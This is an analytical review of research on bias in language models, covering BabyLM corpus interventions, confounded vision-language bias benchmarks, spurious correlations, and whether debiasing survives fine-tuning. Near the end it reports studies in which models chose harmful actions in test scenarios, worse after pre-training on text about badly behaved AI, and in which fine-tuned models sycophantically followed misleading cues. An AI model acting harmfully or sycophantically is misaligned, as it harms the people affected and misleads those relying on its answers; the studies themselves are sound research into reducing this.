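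A model that has learned nothing scores 50 for bias, the same as an unbiased model. Bias and performance correlated at 0.83 across nine BabyLMs and at 0.75 across 16 standard models. Changing the corpus could therefore lower the bias score merely by hindering learning, so each altered corpus needs a control that hinders learning to a similar degree.

Trhlik and colleagues first applied six existing debiasing methods to BERT, LTG-Baseline and LTG-BERT. LTG-BERT has the same architecture as LTG-Baseline but made 1,500 passes through its training data instead of 20, which took about as much compute as training BERT. Two of the methods adjust a finished model's representations, and four train the model further, for example on text with the genders swapped. Counting separate versions for gender and race, the six methods gave about eight variants, each of which changed a model's bias and performance.

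Canonical correlation analysis measures how closely the changes in bias and performance match between two models. It computes a weighted sum of these changes for each model, using the weights that make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible.

| Models compared | First canonical correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT and LTG-Baseline | 0.981 |
| BERT and LTG-BERT | 0.796 |
| LTG-BERT and LTG-Baseline | 0.772 |

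Because the analysis fits the weights to the data, it produces high correlations even for unrelated data. With eight variants and unrelated, normally distributed changes, the first canonical correlation would average 0.68. It would exceed 0.796 about 29 percent of the time, but 0.981 less than 1 percent. The 0.981 for LTG-Baseline is therefore good evidence that it and BERT respond in related ways, while the 0.796 for LTG-BERT is weak evidence. Even a correlation of 0.981 does not mean that the effects are equally large, because correlation ignores scale.

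A more serious limit is that all the variants act on models that are already pre-trained, so the correlation does not test whether changing the corpus would affect BERT and LTG-Baseline in the same way, which is what the small model is meant to predict.

### Training on altered corpora

The researchers then trained LTG-Baseline from scratch on the original corpus and on six altered versions. They plotted bias and performance throughout training.

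| Altered corpus | Bias compared with the original corpus | Performance compared with the original corpus |
|---|---|---|
| A gender-swapped copy follows every sentence with a gendered term | Clearly lower | Lower at first, later almost equal |
| Control: the same number of random sentences duplicated | Slightly lower | Similar drop |
| A language model rewrites toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
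| Toxic sentences removed | Much lower | Slightly lower |
| Control: the same number of non-toxic sentences removed | Smaller reduction than from removing toxic sentences | Similar drop |
| Mentions of gender and race swapped at random | Lower than with gender-swapped copies | Slightly higher |

The controls make these results much more convincing. Duplicating random sentences lowered performance as much as adding gender-swapped copies did but reduced bias much less, so slower learning does not explain most of the reduction in bias. Removing non-toxic sentences also had less effect than removing toxic ones.

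Trhlik and colleagues compared the models after equal numbers of training steps, up to 140,000. Gender-swapped copies enlarged the corpus by about 59 percent, so the model made about 12.6 passes through it instead of 20. Equal steps keep the amount of computation the same, but the model trains fewer times on each original sentence, which may explain some of the early loss in performance. The duplication control has the same disadvantage.

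Rewriting toxic sentences reduced bias less than the researchers expected. They suspect that the rewriting model, Llama-3.3-70B, introduced its own biases into the corpus. The smaller reduction could also be due to chance, because they report runs with different random seeds only for the gender-swapped corpus, where four runs gave similar results.

The random swaps are the best check on whether results from the small model predict those from a larger one. An earlier study applied the same method to RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, and also found less bias and slightly better performance. LTG-Baseline reproduced this pattern with about 800 times fewer GPU-hours. However, this comparison covers only one intervention, and the two studies agree on the direction of its effects but not their exact size. The swaps also mainly tested gender, which changed in 79.0 percent of the passages, while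 race changed in only 5.9 percent.

Removing toxic sentences might do less for BERT than for a model trained on the BabyLM corpus, because about 3.1 percent of sentences in that corpus are toxic, compared with 0.95 percent in a reconstruction of BERT's corpus. LTG-Baseline learns by filling in missing words, and the researchers say that such models cannot substitute for models that generate text from left to right. They recommend using small models to find promising corrections, which must then be tested on larger models.

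### Can a bias score replace a controlled test set?

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure which wording a model prefers, not how often it makes mistakes in use. Trhlik and colleagues cite evidence that such scores correlate only weakly with bias in applications. Opposite biases can also cancel out in the average. A model that prefers the stereotype in 80 percent of gender pairs and 20 percent of an equal number of race pairs would score 50, the ideal result.

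The test material may itself be confounded. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four collections of photographs used to measure gender bias in vision-language models. They trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from other features of the picture. Random guessing would be 50 percent accurate, but the classifiers reached 71 to 81 percent using only a list of the objects present, and 58 to 66 percent using only the background, with the person blacked out.

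The team then altered these features and measured bias again. For models that answer questions, the bias score was the difference between how often the model answered "yes" for men and for women to questions such as whether the person is selfish. For CLIP, which matches pictures to text, the score was the gender imbalance among the 1,000 pictures that best matched a neutral description. The table shows how much the weakest alterations changed the score, as a percentage of its original value.

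| Model and benchmark | Hue shifted | Brightness changed | 10% of objects hidden | Background blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | 5.7% | 1.1% | 31.1% | 165.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, PHASE | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | 6.2% | 1.6% | 41.0% | 103.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, PHASE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 14.7% | 43.1% |

Brightness, the feature least related to gender, had the least effect. Hiding objects also changed the ranking of models. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from least biased to second most biased.

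These percentages can exaggerate small changes. If the gap in "yes" answers rises from 1 to 2 percentage points, the score changes by 100 percent. The altered pictures also don't eliminate confounding, because a blurred background or a partly hidden set of objects can still be related to gender. The experiment shows that the scores depend on context, but not what they would be without its influence.

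Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting each bias score with its average sensitivity to such alterations, Δ. They also suggest combining the two as

Bias × (1 + αΔ)

where α sets the importance of stability. In their example, a model with a bias of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10 percent is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50 percent. The formula agrees only if α is greater than 2. At α = 1, the scores are 0.055 and 0.045, and the less stable model wins. Reporting the two numbers separately avoids this arbitrary choice.

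The wording of a question can distort a score in the same way. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They repeated each question 30 times and then put it in 30 everyday scenarios. Across four models, only about a quarter of the strong preferences remained when the scenario changed. These preferences are harmless, but wording could also distort the score on a test of social bias that phrases each question only one way.

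Bias scores are useful for screening many corpora with little effort, but they cannot replace test sets with a controlled correlation. An evaluator can build such test sets for a language model after choosing a task. For example, the evaluator could fine-tune the original and corrected models to predict occupations from biographies in which gender and occupation are unrelated, then test both on biographies in which the two are correlated in either direction. If the original model's accuracy changed more than the corrected model's, the difference would come from pre-training.

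### Biases from pre-training and from fine-tuning

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) distinguishes associations a model learns during pre-training from those it learns from a narrow fine-tuning set. A model that associates smoking with lung cancer may use that knowledge to answer a logic question instead of reasoning from the stated premises.

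Gui and Ji tested language models on three versions of PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions with two possible answers. The commonsense version agrees with everyday knowledge and serves as the in-distribution test. The anti-sense version swaps or alters events to contradict everyday knowledge, and the non-sense version replaces them with random strings such as "xvua". Without fine-tuning on the task, GPT-4o scored 85 percent on the commonsense version, 67 percent on the anti-sense version and 78 percent on the non-sense version. Gui and Ji attribute the 18-point drop between the commonsense and anti-sense versions to pre-training, although OpenAI's later training of GPT-4o could have contributed.

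On CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, GPT-4o scored about 56 percent on all three versions, which is too close to chance for the stable score to mean much.

Their remedy replaces the names of events with random letters before fine-tuning, so that the names cannot predict the answer. The table shows the accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on PrOntoQA when it gave only the answer.

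| Fine-tuning data | Commonsense | Anti-sense | Non-sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, original names | 99.8% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| 100 examples, random letters | 89.0% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| 90% of the dataset, original names | 100% | 58.0% | 77.3% |
| 90% of the dataset, random letters | 99.3% | 91.5% | 95.5% |

With the original names, the model reached perfect in-distribution accuracy but still failed many anti-sense questions. Replacing the names with random letters helped greatly in this case, but not on CLadder when most of the dataset was available and the model wrote out its reasoning. There, anti-sense accuracy was 95.7 percent with the original names and 94.6 percent with letters.

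The three tests only partly separate the two sources of bias. In the third row, accuracy falls 23 points from commonsense to non-sense questions and another 19 points from non-sense to anti-sense questions. Misleading associations are more likely to explain the second fall than the first, because random strings have no familiar meaning. But fine-tuning on commonsense questions may have strengthened associations that the model already had. Gui and Ji also replaced the names in the test questions, so their results show that hiding the names keeps the bias from affecting the model's answers, not that the model has lost the bias. Separating the sources properly requires giving the same fine-tuning to models with different pre-training.

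### Whether a correction survives fine-tuning

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) approximated this design with existing models. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each other's instruction data as well as their own, with three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases. The results grouped more closely by pre-trained model than by instruction data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for better-separated groups, was 0.104 for grouping by pre-trained model and 0.028 for grouping by instruction data. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped considerably. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the pre-training corpus may not explain the difference between them.

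One of the biases was the tendency to judge a valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After fine-tuning on their usual data, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. Most versions fine-tuned on the other model's data kept the same direction of bias. An evaluator who tested only the pre-trained models would have missed this difference, which fine-tuning brought out.

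Itzhak and colleagues considered it too costly to pre-train the same model on different corpora. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did so in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models, using about 20,000 GPU-hours per run. Their subject was how text about AI affects a model's own behaviour, not social bias. In scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful action, the model trained on the original corpus chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1 percent of the training text, reduced this to 9 percent.

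After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34 and 9 percent, so the correction largely survived. The model trained on a third corpus, which had added documents about badly behaved AI, was worse than the original before fine-tuning, at 51 percent, but better afterwards. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

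In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a clearer reversal. They pre-trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, with two seeds for each mixture. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Stage | Clean corpus | 10% toxic text |
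|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After direct preference optimization, which trains on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The clean corpus gave better results by 8.1 points after pre-training but worse results by 11.4 points after preference training. Li and colleagues suggest that training on toxic text helps a model represent toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress. Linear probes did detect toxicity more accurately in the model trained on more toxic text. This finding is compatible with the BabyLM result, because generating abuse differs from preferring stereotypes. But Trhlik and colleagues tested their altered corpora only before fine-tuning, so their ranking of the corpora might also change afterwards.

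Fine-tuning can also introduce biases that the pre-trained model hardly shows. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared five pre-trained models with their fine-tuned versions. Four of the pre-trained models changed their answers to follow a misleading cue only about 0.2 to 4 percent as often as their fine-tuned versions. In the butterfly study, Vo and colleagues followed Olmo-3-7B through its later training. Strong preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent of prompts, while those that persisted after rewording rose only from 9.8 to 12.6 percent.

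*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) argues that once a pre-trained model is unbiased, its fine-tuned versions will be essentially unbiased too. Its evidence is that weight changes that debias a pre-trained model also debias its instruction-tuned version. This suggests that the two models share a bias, but not that fine-tuning adds none. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. On two classification tasks, reducing bias in the pre-trained model had little effect on the final classifier, and bias in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation.

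Both can be right about different biases and fine-tuning data, so an evaluator should test the original and corrected models before and after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pre-training, so it is practical to repeat this comparison with several seeds and datasets, including one that contains the original bias. Repeating the fine-tuning does not show how much the results would vary between pre-training runs. Using small models is the way to estimate that variation with the least compute.
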